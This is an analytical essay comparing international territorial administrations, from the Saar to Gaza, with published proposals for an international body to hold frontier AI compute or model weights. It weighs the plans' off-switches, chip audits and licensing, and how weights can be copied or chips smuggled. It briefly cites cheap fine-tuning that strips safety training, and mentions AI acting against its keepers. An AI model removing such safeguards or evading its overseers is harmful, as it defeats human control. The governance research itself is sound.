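# What international territorial administrations teach about international control of frontier AI

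## What international territorial administration is and where it has been tried

International territorial administration is the government of a territory, in whole or large part, by an international body instead of a state. The League of Nations governed the Saar, a coal basin between France and Germany, from 1920 to 1935. The United Nations governed East Timor from 1999 to 2002, and in 2026 a new body, the Board of Peace, is trying to start governing Gaza. The administrator (the international body, or the person at its head) gets its powers from a mandate, which is a treaty, resolution or other legal text that sets out what it may do and, usually, for how long.

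This history is relevant to artificial intelligence because several proposals would give an international body control of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time) or of the computing power behind it. No such body exists. International organisations have often inspected things that states fight over but have seldom taken full control of them, and the cases of full control have mostly involved land.

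### Definitions

The standard accounts differ in how broadly they define international territorial administration. *You, the People* (Chesterman, 2003) uses the term "transitional administration" and covers only operations in which the UN held some form of executive control while it built up a state's institutions. *International Governance of War-Torn Territories* (Caplan, 2005) examines four cases from the 1990s: Bosnia and Herzegovina, Eastern Slavonia (a region of Croatia), Kosovo and East Timor. In a review of Caplan's book, Vogel (2006) noted that these operations differed from earlier missions in that the outsiders could "make and enforce local laws".

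*From Danzig to East Timor and Beyond* (Wilde, 2001) covers a much wider range of cases, including refugee camps in Kenya under the UN's refugee agency and single international appointments in otherwise local governments. Under the 1995 peace agreement for Bosnia, for example, the International Monetary Fund appointed the first governor of the country's central bank, and the president of the European Court of Human Rights appointed some of the judges on its constitutional court.

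An administrator's decrees apply directly to the inhabitants, with no national parliament in between. This is striking to a lawyer because an ordinary international organisation binds its member states, and each state then passes whatever laws it needs to comply. Stahn (2018), in *Accountability And Legitimacy In Practice*, counts international territorial administration among the first areas of international law in which states lost their monopoly on public authority.

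Scholars have not settled on one definition. Pamuk (2010) lists criteria that most of them accept, including that the area forms all or part of a state's territory and that the administration has a time limit. Neither criterion fits every case. The victors of the First World War made Danzig, a German port on the Baltic, a free city under League of Nations protection with no end date. In 1999 the UN regarded East Timor as a colony still awaiting self-determination, not as part of Indonesia, whose army held it. A looser definition, an international body governing where a state normally would, covers both cases.

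### What it is not

International territorial administration most closely resembles trusteeship. After 1919 the victors divided up former German and Ottoman territories as League "mandates" (here meaning the territory's status, not an administrator's legal instructions), and after 1945 the UN continued the idea in its trusteeship system. In both systems a state governed the territory, as Britain did in Tanganyika, and the international body reviewed how it governed. Article 81 of the UN Charter allows the UN itself to act as trustee, but it never did. Article 78 excludes territories that have become UN members from the system, and Wilde thought this might have ruled out trusteeship for Kosovo.

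Not everyone believes the legal line marks a moral difference. Wilde later published a book on the subject subtitled "How Trusteeship and the Civilizing Mission Never Went Away", which Orford (2010) reviewed with two others in *International Territorial Administration*. Chesterman thought decolonisation might be a fitting model for these missions, but he understood why diplomats avoid the language, since a third of the world's people had lived under colonial rule only half a century earlier.

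Military occupation differs from international territorial administration in what the law lets the outsider change. Chesterman explains that under the Hague Regulations of 1907 and the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949, an occupying army must restore public order, but it must also respect existing laws unless absolutely prevented, and it has little freedom to alter institutions. An administrator usually arrives to alter them, and so needs some further authority. Two occupation bodies legislated in much the same way as the UN missions, so Stahn discusses them alongside those missions. The Allied Control Council in Germany after 1945 created labour courts and levied taxes, and the Coalition Provisional Authority in Iraq issued orders on every area of civil life in 2003 and 2004. Both were organs of the occupying states, so they fall outside the definition used here.

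The distinction is one of legal title and can be hard to see in practice. Chesterman wrote that the UN in Kosovo and the international High Representative in Bosnia "govern through military occupation".

Traditional peacekeeping rests on consent, impartiality and minimal use of force, and leaves government to whoever already runs the country. During the 1990s the UN gave its peacekeeping missions more and more civilian tasks, which blurred the boundary between peacekeeping and territorial administration. In Somalia, for example, the head of a UN force declared which penal code was the law of the land. The UN did little to clarify the distinction. As of 2003, its Department of Peacekeeping Operations still managed the territorial administrations too, which Chesterman called a historical accident. The arrangement lasted because governments were reluctant to accept administering territory as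 a proper task for the UN.

### Why states chose it

States have mostly turned to international administration when each of them found it easier to accept than a rival's control. Penatzer, writing in *Compact*, traces the logic back to the Shanghai International Settlement of 1863, in which foreign powers shared the government of a port that none would leave to another. In 1919 the peacemakers had promised Poland access to the sea, but the port that could provide it, Danzig, was a German city. Polish rule would have overridden the inhabitants, while German rule would have left Poland's trade dependent on Germany. The Saar's coal was meant to compensate France for its ruined mines, but the Saar's people were German. In 1962 the Netherlands was willing to leave West New Guinea to the UN but not to hand it directly to Indonesia. The explanation works less well for East Timor, where Indonesia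 was giving up its claim and no other state was pressing one. The UN filled a gap in government there. A UN panel on peace operations, which Wilde quotes, described the missions of 1999 as a response to places "where local authority did not exist or was not able to function". In Kosovo, rivalry and the collapse of local authority coincided.

### The two legal bases

Administrators have usually drawn their authority to govern from an agreement between the parties to a dispute, a binding decision of the UN Security Council, or both. The Council makes these decisions under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to respond to threats to international peace by imposing measures on a state without that state's consent. A substantive decision needs votes in favour from nine of the Council's fifteen members. Any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and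 the United States) can veto it by voting against it, but an abstention does not count as a veto.

The "agreement of the parties" behind these administrations has been less democratic than the phrase suggests. Germany was a defeated state when it signed the Treaty of Versailles, which gave the League its powers in the Saar and Danzig. Indonesia and the Netherlands settled the future of West New Guinea between themselves. The European Union's administration of the divided Bosnian city of Mostar, which began in 1994, had one of the broadest lists of signatories: the local administrations of both halves of the city, the Bosnian government and the EU's members.

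Stahn traces the lawmaking powers of the missions in Eastern Slavonia, Kosovo and East Timor to Chapter VII. But in all three cases, the Council acted after the parties had reached an agreement. Croatia and the local Serbs had signed one on Eastern Slavonia in November 1995. Yugoslavia had accepted a peace plan for Kosovo in June 1999, under NATO bombing. Indonesia and Portugal had agreed in May 1999 on a vote in East Timor and on what would follow it. None of these cases shows the Council installing an administrator that the state in possession openly refused to accept. Chapter VII seems to have served mainly to prevent a party that later regretted its consent from simply withdrawing it.

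The one attempt at this came from the UN General Assembly, whose resolutions do not normally bind states. In 1966 it ended South Africa's League of Nations mandate over Namibia, and in 1967 it set up a council to govern the territory until independence. South Africa did not leave. Wilde reports that by 1971 an official who worked with the council was comparing it to the governments-in-exile of the Second World War.

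An administrator may also end up with more power than its mandate explicitly grants. Stahn shows that the High Representative in Bosnia and the UN mission in Somalia inferred much of their authority to make rules from necessity and from their own reading of their mandates.

### The range of powers

Danzig was under relatively light international control. The city had its own parliament and government, and Poland conducted its foreign relations. The League's High Commissioner ruled on disputes between Danzig and Poland, and the city needed the League's consent to amend its constitution or host a military base. The League could also ask the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, for an opinion. In 1935 the court found that a Nazi change to Danzig's penal code encroached arbitrarily on individual liberty.

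The peace agreement for Cambodia went much further. It put every official body working in foreign affairs, defence, finance, public security and information under the UN's "direct control", as far as strict neutrality required. The UN's Special Representative alone decided how much control that required, and could issue directives that bound all the Cambodian parties. Penatzer puts the mission at 15,000 soldiers and 5,000 administrators. But the existing ministries still did the daily work, so the UN supervised them very closely without governing the country itself.

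Bosnia has its own elected government, but the High Representative can impose laws and dismiss officials. These decisions have ranged from a framework for privatising banks to a uniform licence plate.

In the fullest form of international territorial administration, the administrator is the government. The UN mission in Kosovo used its first regulation to give all legislative and executive authority to its head, the Special Representative. Within five months it had also taken control of the treasury by setting up a fiscal authority and a banking authority. In both Kosovo and East Timor, the UN also had to build court systems almost from nothing. The League's commission in the Saar had similar power seventy years earlier. Its decrees were law, and it only had to consult an elected advisory council. In June 1923 the Saar's party leaders protested that the commission did not tell the council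 how it spent taxpayers' money.

An international administration can have full power to make law and still make little new law. Stahn describes the UN's work in Eastern Slavonia as mostly executive. The UN was returning the region to Croatia, and one of its main legal acts there, in May 1997, was to strike out the local Serb authorities' legislation and restore Croatian law. Missions that were building new institutions, as in Kosovo and East Timor, legislated far more.

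### The cases

The table lists the main cases, and Wilde gives the treaties and resolutions for those up to 2001. "Governed" means that the administrator was the government, and "supervised" means that local or national authorities governed under its control or oversight.

| Territory and dates | Extent | Legal basis | Administrator's powers | Intended end state | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
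| Saar, 1920–1935 | Governed | Treaty of Versailles | Law, courts, taxes and administration; France owned the mines | A vote after fifteen years: League rule, France or Germany | Voters chose Germany |
| Danzig, 1920–1939 | Supervised | Treaty of Versailles | Disputes with Poland; guarantee of the constitution | None: a permanent free city | Germany annexed it |
| Trieste, 1947–1954 | Never took effect | Peace treaty with Italy | A governor of the Security Council's choosing, beside an elected assembly | None: a permanent free territory | The Council never chose a governor; Italy and Yugoslavia divided the territory |
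| West New Guinea, 1962–1963 | Governed | Dutch–Indonesian agreement; General Assembly Resolution 1752 | Full executive authority | Transfer to Indonesia, then a consultation of the inhabitants | Indonesia took over and kept the territory after a disputed consultation in 1969 |
| Namibia (UN Council), 1967–1990 | Never took effect | General Assembly Resolution 2248 | Full government, on paper | Independence | South Africa kept control on the ground |
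| Namibia (transition mission), 1989–1990 | Supervised | Security Council Resolutions 435 and 632, with South Africa's consent | Supervision and control of elections | Independence | Independence in 1990 |
| Cambodia, 1992–1993 | Supervised | Paris agreements; Resolution 745 | Control of five fields; conduct of elections | An elected government | A coalition took office after the vote |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina, 1995– | Supervised | Dayton agreement; Resolution 1031 | Power to impose laws and dismiss officials | A state that can manage without the office | Still open |
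| Eastern Slavonia, 1996–1998 | Governed | Croatian–Serb agreement; Resolution 1037 (Chapter VII) | Mainly executive authority | Return to Croatia | Returned on schedule |
| Kosovo, 1999– | Governed until 2008 | Resolution 1244 (Chapter VII), after a peace plan | All legislative and executive authority, and the courts | Left open | Kosovo declared independence in 2008; the mandate continues |
| East Timor, 1999–2002 | Governed | Resolution 1272 (Chapter VII), after an Indonesian–Portuguese agreement | All legislative and executive authority, and the courts | Independence | Independence in 2002 |
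| Gaza, 2026– | Not yet in effect | US-brokered ceasefire plan; Resolution 2803 | Oversight of a Palestinian technocratic committee; a stabilisation force | A reformed Palestinian Authority and a path to statehood | Still open |

International bodies have fully governed only five of these territories, and none of the five had much more than two million inhabitants. The UN governed West New Guinea for seven months. Cambodia, several times more populous than any of the five, kept its own ministries throughout the UN mission there.

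Two cases were still changing in late 2026. In Bosnia the High Representative, Christian Schmidt, left on 1 July. The ambassadors who oversee the office named a deputy, Louis Crishock, as acting head and promised to appoint a successor within two weeks, according to Federalna's *PIC imenovao Louisa J. Crishocka za vršioca dužnosti visokog predstavnika za BiH* (2026). More than three months later they had not appointed one because Washington and the European governments disagreed, as Šajinović (2026) reported in *OHR ostao bez prvog čovjeka, ali pravi problem je mnogo veći*. In Gaza the Board of Peace was still waiting to begin. Its envoy, Nickolay Mladenov, told the Security Council on 30 November that Israel had agreed to the first deployment of the stabilisation force, according to Naharnet's *Trump meets 'Board of Peace' on Gaza plan* (2026). He described the handover to a technocratic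 government as still to come.

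## Proposals for an international body to hold frontier AI or compute

International control of frontier AI exists only in proposals. Researchers have published at least seven since 2023, ranging from a short sketch to a full draft treaty. "International control" means something different in almost every one.

### Five degrees of control

Reporting is the weakest degree of control. Developers tell an outside body what they are training and on how many chips, and the body does not check what they say. The EU, the United States and China had all introduced domestic reporting requirements of this kind by 2025, but the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight. Inspection means that the body sends its own people to check. Licensing requires a developer to get the body's permission before it starts a large training run, the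 long computation that produces a model.

A body with the technical power to switch off chips can do so itself, through a mechanism in the chip or the data centre, even if the owner objects. A body with possession holds either the chips or the model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough compute (specialised chips and the data centres that house them) can run the model.

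Reporting, inspection and licensing depend on the owner's obedience. A company that trains a model without a licence breaks the law, but it still has the machines to do it. Giving an outside body an off-switch, or possession of the AI or compute, changes what the company can do. Here "custody" means only these two powers, and a "custody body" is a proposed international organisation that would have at least one of them. An off-switch is the narrower power, since its holder can stop a model but cannot use one. Licensing differs from possession in much the same way as the League of Nations' supervision of Danzig differed from its government of the Saar.

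### Plans for custody

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a consortium that would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop AI beyond a set level. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, loosely means AI that can do most of the mental work that people do. The consortium's researchers would work in a single closed facility, perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore, although the paper also considers a network of fewer than ten laboratories. They would first try to match existing models with designs they could prove safe, and would stop building if they failed. Any state could join the treaty, but only vetted scientists could take part in the research. Members would share the benefits, beginning with scientific results such as new medicines.

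Members would ban every training run outside the consortium that exceeded a limit, which Hausenloy and his co-authors suggested setting at 10²⁴ floating-point operations (single arithmetical steps). Cloud companies already track their customers' computing use, so governments would order them to block larger runs. Members would also refuse to sell advanced chips to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

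*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research group Forethought, describes a project with fewer members, modeled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental consortium that built an early global satellite network. Nine countries would found it: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, on which the chip industry depends. Other governments could buy in. Forethought hopes that China would, and leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make that easier.

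The project would hire one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic or Google DeepMind, to build AGI and eventually superintelligence, AI that far surpasses humans. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, and it would own the resulting models. Forethought proposes putting half the data centres in the United States and half in other founding countries, and giving the leaders of every founding member access to kill switches. If the technology allows it, each founder would also keep one part of the encrypted model weights. These precautions are meant to keep the United States from seizing the data centres once AGI exists.

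Forethought is less clear about what members may do on their own. In the summary of its plan, members ban all frontier training outside the project. The draft treaty instead leaves room for other developers through licensing. A member may train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations if the project approves and can verify that the model will not gain the ability to meaningfully automate AI research. Non-members that respect the same limit and do not attack members would receive a share of the profits and access to some models. Members would exclude non-members that do not meet these conditions from AI-related trade.

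Another plan from 2026 would create an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources (IOCCR). Member states would gather most of the world's frontier compute at a few monitored sites, starting with the largest existing training centres, and would allow research above a compute threshold only there. The IOCCR would supervise that research and let states use the resulting models for approved purposes. If a state broke the rules, the IOCCR could cut off its access first to the best models, then to all advanced models, and finally to computing power. The IOCCR could use advanced AI itself only for a few tasks, such as making AI safer and building defences against misuse.

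Member states would collectively have their own off-switch, as a check on both the organisation and each other. Any willing state could join, and the plan is for France, the UK and the EU to start, although most of the chips are elsewhere. As conditions stabilised, states would regain control of a growing share of compute, under quotas that took account of population and need.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sets out four institutions that governments could build step by step. National regulators would require companies to report large training runs, and later to get approval for them. An International AI Agency would make the national systems consistent and monitor them. It would resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, only countries whose regulation the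 agency had certified could import the most advanced chips. The United States, its allies and private companies would jointly carry out frontier training runs at highly secure sites.

Only this partnership would amount to custody. It would start with a pilot project, then absorb the remaining projects, and later seek agreements with adversaries. The rest of Belfield's scheme relies on checks that leave the chips with their owners. In one check, an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing.

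A multinational project can also have its own models without controlling anyone else's. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo from an Oxford-led group, proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with substantial AI resources that cannot stay at the frontier alone. It puts the US share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%. The partners would pool chips, researchers and data, with a few core facilities, and train their own frontier models.

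The project is meant to make its members less dependent on foreign AI, and cost is a large part of the argument for it. Abecassis and colleagues project that the price of a leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of a leading computing cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. The partners would not forbid anything outside their project, so American and Chinese companies would carry on as before and the world would have one more frontier developer.

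### Plans that stop short of custody

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, has produced the most detailed treaty text. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Within 120 days, each government would have to bring every cluster more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 in total in 2025) into facilities that it had declared to an international technical body. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger centre and use them remotely.

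The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve each run in writing, and the technical body could order a pause. Sixteen H100s perform at most about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At that speed, they would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and about two years to reach 10²⁴, so the owner of an unmonitored cluster could not complete a forbidden run quickly.

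The limits would become less effective over time, however. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations now would take 10²² in a little over four years, and its developer would no longer have to report it. They would therefore also restrict research into AI methods and let the technical body propose lower limits.

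The draft comes close to custody where it would require governments to provide the technical body, on request, with the finished model and copies saved during training. But inspectors could not take data out of the training facility, and the owner would keep the chips.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents its recommendation, "Plan A", as a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as essentially an arms control deal in which the two governments jointly regulate frontier AI. According to the summary *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the governments would track 98.5% of chips through audited sites, using verification technology that would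 take a year or two to develop.

Companies would keep their models under Plan A. Instead of a custody body, the AI Futures Project wants "mutually assured compute destruction", in which rival states could each threaten to destroy the other's computing power. This is a kind of off-switch, but no international organisation would hold it.

The table shows where each plan falls on the five degrees. Belfield's partnership has its own row because it differs so much from his other institutions. A dash means the plan gives the body no clear power of that kind.

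| Plan | Reporting | Inspection | Licensing | Switch-off | Possession |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multinational AGI Consortium | Cloud companies track large runs | Members check one another | Ban above 10²⁴ operations | Over its own training runs | All frontier models, in one facility |
| Intelsat-based project | Members' large runs | Oversight of those runs | Above 10²⁷ operations | Leaders of founding members | Project owns the models; founders split the weights |
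| IOCCR | Chip production and shipments | Constant monitoring of sites | Approved uses only | Member states, collectively | Most frontier compute |
| Belfield's agency and chip agreement | Large runs and data centres | Monitoring of national systems; later, site audits | National approval of runs; chip imports for certified countries | – | – |
| Belfield's allied partnership | – | – | – | – | Joint training runs at shared sites |
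| Bridge-power partnership | – | – | – | – | Its own models only |
| Plan A | All AI research is public | Audited chip sites | Joint US–Chinese regulation | Rival governments, by threat of destruction | – |
| MIRI draft agreement | Chip clusters and training runs | Inspectors on site | 10²² to 10²⁴ operations; ban above that | Orders to pause, with no technical switch | – |

The proposed limits on training compute differ by a factor of a thousand. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, which is twenty times the limit in the MAGIC and MIRI plans and a fiftieth of the limit in Forethought's. The lower limit would therefore ban models already in wide use, while the higher one would allow several further generations.

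### What governments and firms have accepted

By early December 2026, no government or company had accepted anything close to international custody of frontier AI or compute. On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The vice president used the occasion of the accord to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

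The accord may become stricter, since Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving it legal force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that in December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. This is a kind of inspection, but the companies choose and pay the inspectors, and no international body takes part.

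On 30 November, in *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they want AI companies to agree on these limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability. Such an agreement would restrict what companies build but leave them in control of it. Altman and Brockman also credit commercial competition with helping to prevent a concentration of power, a view that is hard to reconcile with having a single world developer.

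In 2023 the same two men, with their co-founder Ilya Sutskever, had called for an "IAEA" for superintelligence, and the UN Secretary-General supported the idea. Governments have not created such an agency. China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which would harmonise safety standards and monitor compliance, according to an article on Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law. Even as proposed, its oversight would go no further than inspection.

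### The argument over custody

Hausenloy and colleagues think that inspection comes too late, because auditors usually test a model after the developer has trained it, and a model may gain dangerous abilities during training. Governments did not have to wait for someone to build a biological weapon before controlling the technology, so the same should be possible for AI. They therefore want supervisors who watch the training and can abort it. This is an argument against relying on tests of finished models, but a much weaker one against licensing. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors review the code before a run begins, and the technical body can order a halt partway through. Custody would add a way to stop a developer who ignores the order.

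The case for the IOCCR rests more on the risk of cheating. The Soviet Union signed the treaty against biological weapons and then secretly ran a weapons programme with about 40,000 people. Western intelligence did not grasp the programme's scale until defectors revealed it. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb. The argument is that a state would find it harder to cheat undetected if most chips were at a few shared sites.

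A custody body can guard only the chips it knows about. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s or equivalent. For smaller ones, inspectors would need the help of domestic authorities, and a government could sabotage its own count. The concentration of the industry helps both inspectors and a custody body. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the controlled nuclear goods has between six and 59 manufacturers.

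Custody has a stronger advantage where developers would follow the rules but still race one another. A monopoly would let its holder slow down at a dangerous moment, and Forethought thinks even a pause of a few months could be very valuable. The holder could also hold back the most dangerous uses and protect the weights more easily. If several countries shared control, no single one could use superintelligence to dominate the rest. Forethought supports the idea only tentatively, because an international project might be slow or incompetent, and a single developer could abuse its power and would probably innovate less.

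The AI Futures Project also fears that one person or a tiny group could end up controlling the world's only superintelligences, but it proposes nearly the opposite design. It would rather have many companies at the frontier, all working in public. Whether that is safer depends on whether governments could restrain dozens of capable developers once everyone could read the research. The project's scenario assumes that verification works well enough, and Forethought's plan assumes that the founding members can restrain one another, but neither assumption has really been tested.

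Supporters of a ban oppose building superintelligence at all under present conditions. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody, including an international body, knows how to give advanced AI systems human values. An international monopoly might end the race and still build something it could not control. They accept that a halt, possibly for decades, would mean giving up useful AI and the United States losing its lead. Yet they list a cautious, globally monitored development project among the possible conditions for lifting the restrictions, so they disagree with supporters of custody partly about whether the halt or the project should come first. MAGIC is somewhere between the two positions, since its researchers would also stop if they could not show that their designs were safe.

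Other sceptics doubt that a single institution is the right goal. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) observed that the search for one had faded within a year of the 2023 proposals, because the problems were too complex and the actors too varied. Researchers have since resumed the search, but governments have not. A related objection is that a "CERN for AI", a shared laboratory modelled on Europe's particle-physics centre, would distract from regulating the companies already at the frontier. This objection is partly persuasive against the bridge-power partnership, which would have no authority over those companies. Abecassis and colleagues reply that members with their own frontier models would have more influence in negotiations over AI rules, and that a responsible project could push rivals to improve as they compete for researchers.

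Domestic politics may be a greater obstacle than any of these. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that Plan A has an American president quickly compel the laboratories, reorganise their computing and bind the country to a long international regime. But private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls legislation and spending, and the courts rule on property claims. The objection is stronger against custody, because Plan A lets companies keep their models. American law does let the government take private property for public use, as Scher and colleagues point out, but the government must pay compensation.

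Hausenloy and colleagues left political feasibility out of their paper. Forethought admits that many of the threats other countries might use to bring the United States into its proposed project are far from likely today, but thinks this could change if political leaders came to believe that AGI was close and that anyone without a share in it risked losing all power.

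## How far a data centre resembles a governed territory

No custody body exists to study, so evidence about how one would fare has to come from other institutions. The argument for looking to territorial administrations has three premises:

1. Territorial administrators and AI custody bodies both take over something that rival powers will not leave to one another.
2. Certain features made territorial administrations work or fail.
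3. The mechanism behind each of those features would also operate in AI custody.

If all three hold, the same features should matter for a custody body.

This is an argument from analogy, and such an argument needs more than a long list of similarities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* illustrates this with swans and line segments. "Has the same colour as" and "is the same length as" obey the same logical rules, but if swans of the same colour gather in groups, nobody would infer that lines of the same length do too. The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed stricter conditions in 1966. The known similarities must be causally connected to the feature being inferred, and the second case must not lack any essential part of that causal connection. Physicists once modelled heat conduction on fluid flow, but in Hesse's view the analogy became unacceptable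 when they discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds Hesse's conditions somewhat too strict, and adds that what counts as essential depends on what the argument is for. A data centre may therefore resemble a territory well enough for one lesson but not for another. The entry also distinguishes between showing that a conclusion is probable and showing that it deserves to be taken seriously. The territorial record can at best show that a conclusion about AI deserves to be taken seriously.

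### Objections to the premises

The premise about rivalry rests on the pattern that Penatzer, in Compact, traced back to Shanghai. AI fits that pattern only partly, because the United States and China can both have frontier AI at the same time, whereas Poland and Germany could not both have Danzig. Each can keep what it has and try to deter the other, which the claimants to Danzig could not do.

Governments also show little sign of finding each other's AI intolerable. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) finds no political appetite for anything remotely as elaborate as the IAEA. The Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024, does not mention an AI agency.

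A defender can reply that the premise assumes states have already decided to found a custody body, which they would hardly do unless they had come to fear one another's control of AI. Such changes of mind have happened. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some of them describe the years from 1944 to 1951, when great powers seriously discussed giving atomic energy to an international body, although the main proposal, the Baruch Plan, failed. The reply is fair, but it means the premise holds only if states come to have that fear. The territorial record may help in designing a custody body, but it is poor evidence on whether states will ever want one.

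One objection to the premise about features is that the cases are few and their outcomes disputed. Many observers called the UN mission in Cambodia a success, but Penatzer points out that its disarmament process left those who gave up their weapons exposed to the Khmer Rouge, and that Hun Sen was back in power five years after the UN left. If people cannot agree on which missions worked, they will struggle to say why. Still, some causes are visible in a single case. The UN's council for Namibia, for example, failed because South Africa stayed. Successes are harder to explain this way because several things usually went right at once.

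*International AI Institutions*, a literature review from LawAI, argues that proposals modelled on organisations founded decades ago often underestimate how much global governance has changed. States now tend to extend existing rules or adapt existing institutions, and the United States increasingly prefers non-binding agreements to treaties. This is a problem for the record of international territorial administration, which begins in 1920, but less of one now that the record includes the Board of Peace, recently founded for Gaza.

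The premise about mechanisms is the weakest. Much of what happened to territorial administrators happened because people lived in the places they governed, and nobody lives in a data centre. Each mechanism has to be examined separately to see whether this difference matters, which requires knowing who would fill each role in the AI case.

### Who corresponds to whom

| In a governed territory | In AI custody | How good the match is |
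|---|---|---|
| Territory: land, buildings, mines | Data centre: chips, buildings, power supply | Good for chips, poor for model weights |
| Population | Users and the public | Poor: they live in every country and have no claim to govern the site |
| Local elite: party leaders, officials, militias | Company staff: executives and engineers | Good for know-how; but staff have no voters or fighters behind them, and can resign |
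| Host state, such as Croatia in Eastern Slavonia | The state where the data centre stands, probably the United States | Good in law, poor in relative power |
| Neighbouring claimant, such as Poland in Danzig | Rival power, probably China | Partial: the rival wants the capability, not the site, and can build its own |
| Administrator | Custody body | Good: both have a mandate from states and need their money and cooperation |

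Some of the parties to AI custody have no real counterpart in a territory. A company's shareholders own what the custody body would take over. A data centre also depends on foreign suppliers. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes the chipmaker TSMC in Taiwan and the chip-equipment maker ASML in the Netherlands as irreplaceable for now, and a site that could not replace its chips would soon fall behind. Unlike land, a capable enough AI system might also act against its keepers' wishes.

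Unlike a governed territory, a data centre has no electorate and no government in waiting, so a body that held one in custody would have no obvious successor to hand it to. The League of Nations could hand the Saar to Germany because the Saarlanders had voted for German rule.

### Copying

When the UN returned Eastern Slavonia to Croatia, no one else still held the territory, but someone else can keep a copy of model weights after they are returned. A thief who copies weights leaves the original in place, so the custody body may not notice, and no later agreement can reliably recover the copy. Hatz reports that the release of trained weights has no direct parallel in the nuclear case either.

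This is Hesse's heat problem in another form. Lessons that depend on a holder excluding everyone else apply to land but not to model weights, which can be copied. Secrecy is unlikely to solve this problem for long. A study by the philosopher Toby Ord, included in Hatz's review, examined Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project and concluded that key AI ideas would leak even under security as tight as at Los Alamos.

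Whoever has the weights can also change the model. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites an experiment in which researchers broke a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. Anyone can now run compressed versions of smaller models on consumer hardware, where no cloud company can monitor them.

Chips are much more like land than finished models are. Critics of an "IAEA for AI" often object that AI is intangible software. Belfield replies that this is true of the finished model but not of its training. He estimated in 2024 that a frontier training run in 2030 could use tens of millions of H100-equivalent chips and five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses. Hardware can't be sent over a network, but individual chips can be smuggled. Gomes reports that by December 2025 the US Department of Justice had broken up a ring that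 smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in about eight months.

The comparison with territory therefore suits plans to gather compute at a few sites better than plans to guard a model or build a remote off-switch. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international proposals depend on devices that do not yet exist in a form reliable enough for governance, including on-chip meters and enforcement built into the hardware. The League and the UN governed with police, soldiers and clerks, so they did not depend on new technology.

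### Speed

The Saar's coal was worth about as much to its neighbours at the end of League rule as at the beginning, but a frontier model loses its lead within months. The best evidence of this loss comes from open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the weights.

Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures the lag of open models by how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the lag was 93 days for the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 177 days for the best American one. The research group Epoch AI, using a different index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a wider gap for hacking skills, of six to seven months. The UN administered West New Guinea for seven months, the shortest full administration of a territory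 and about as long as the widest of these gaps.

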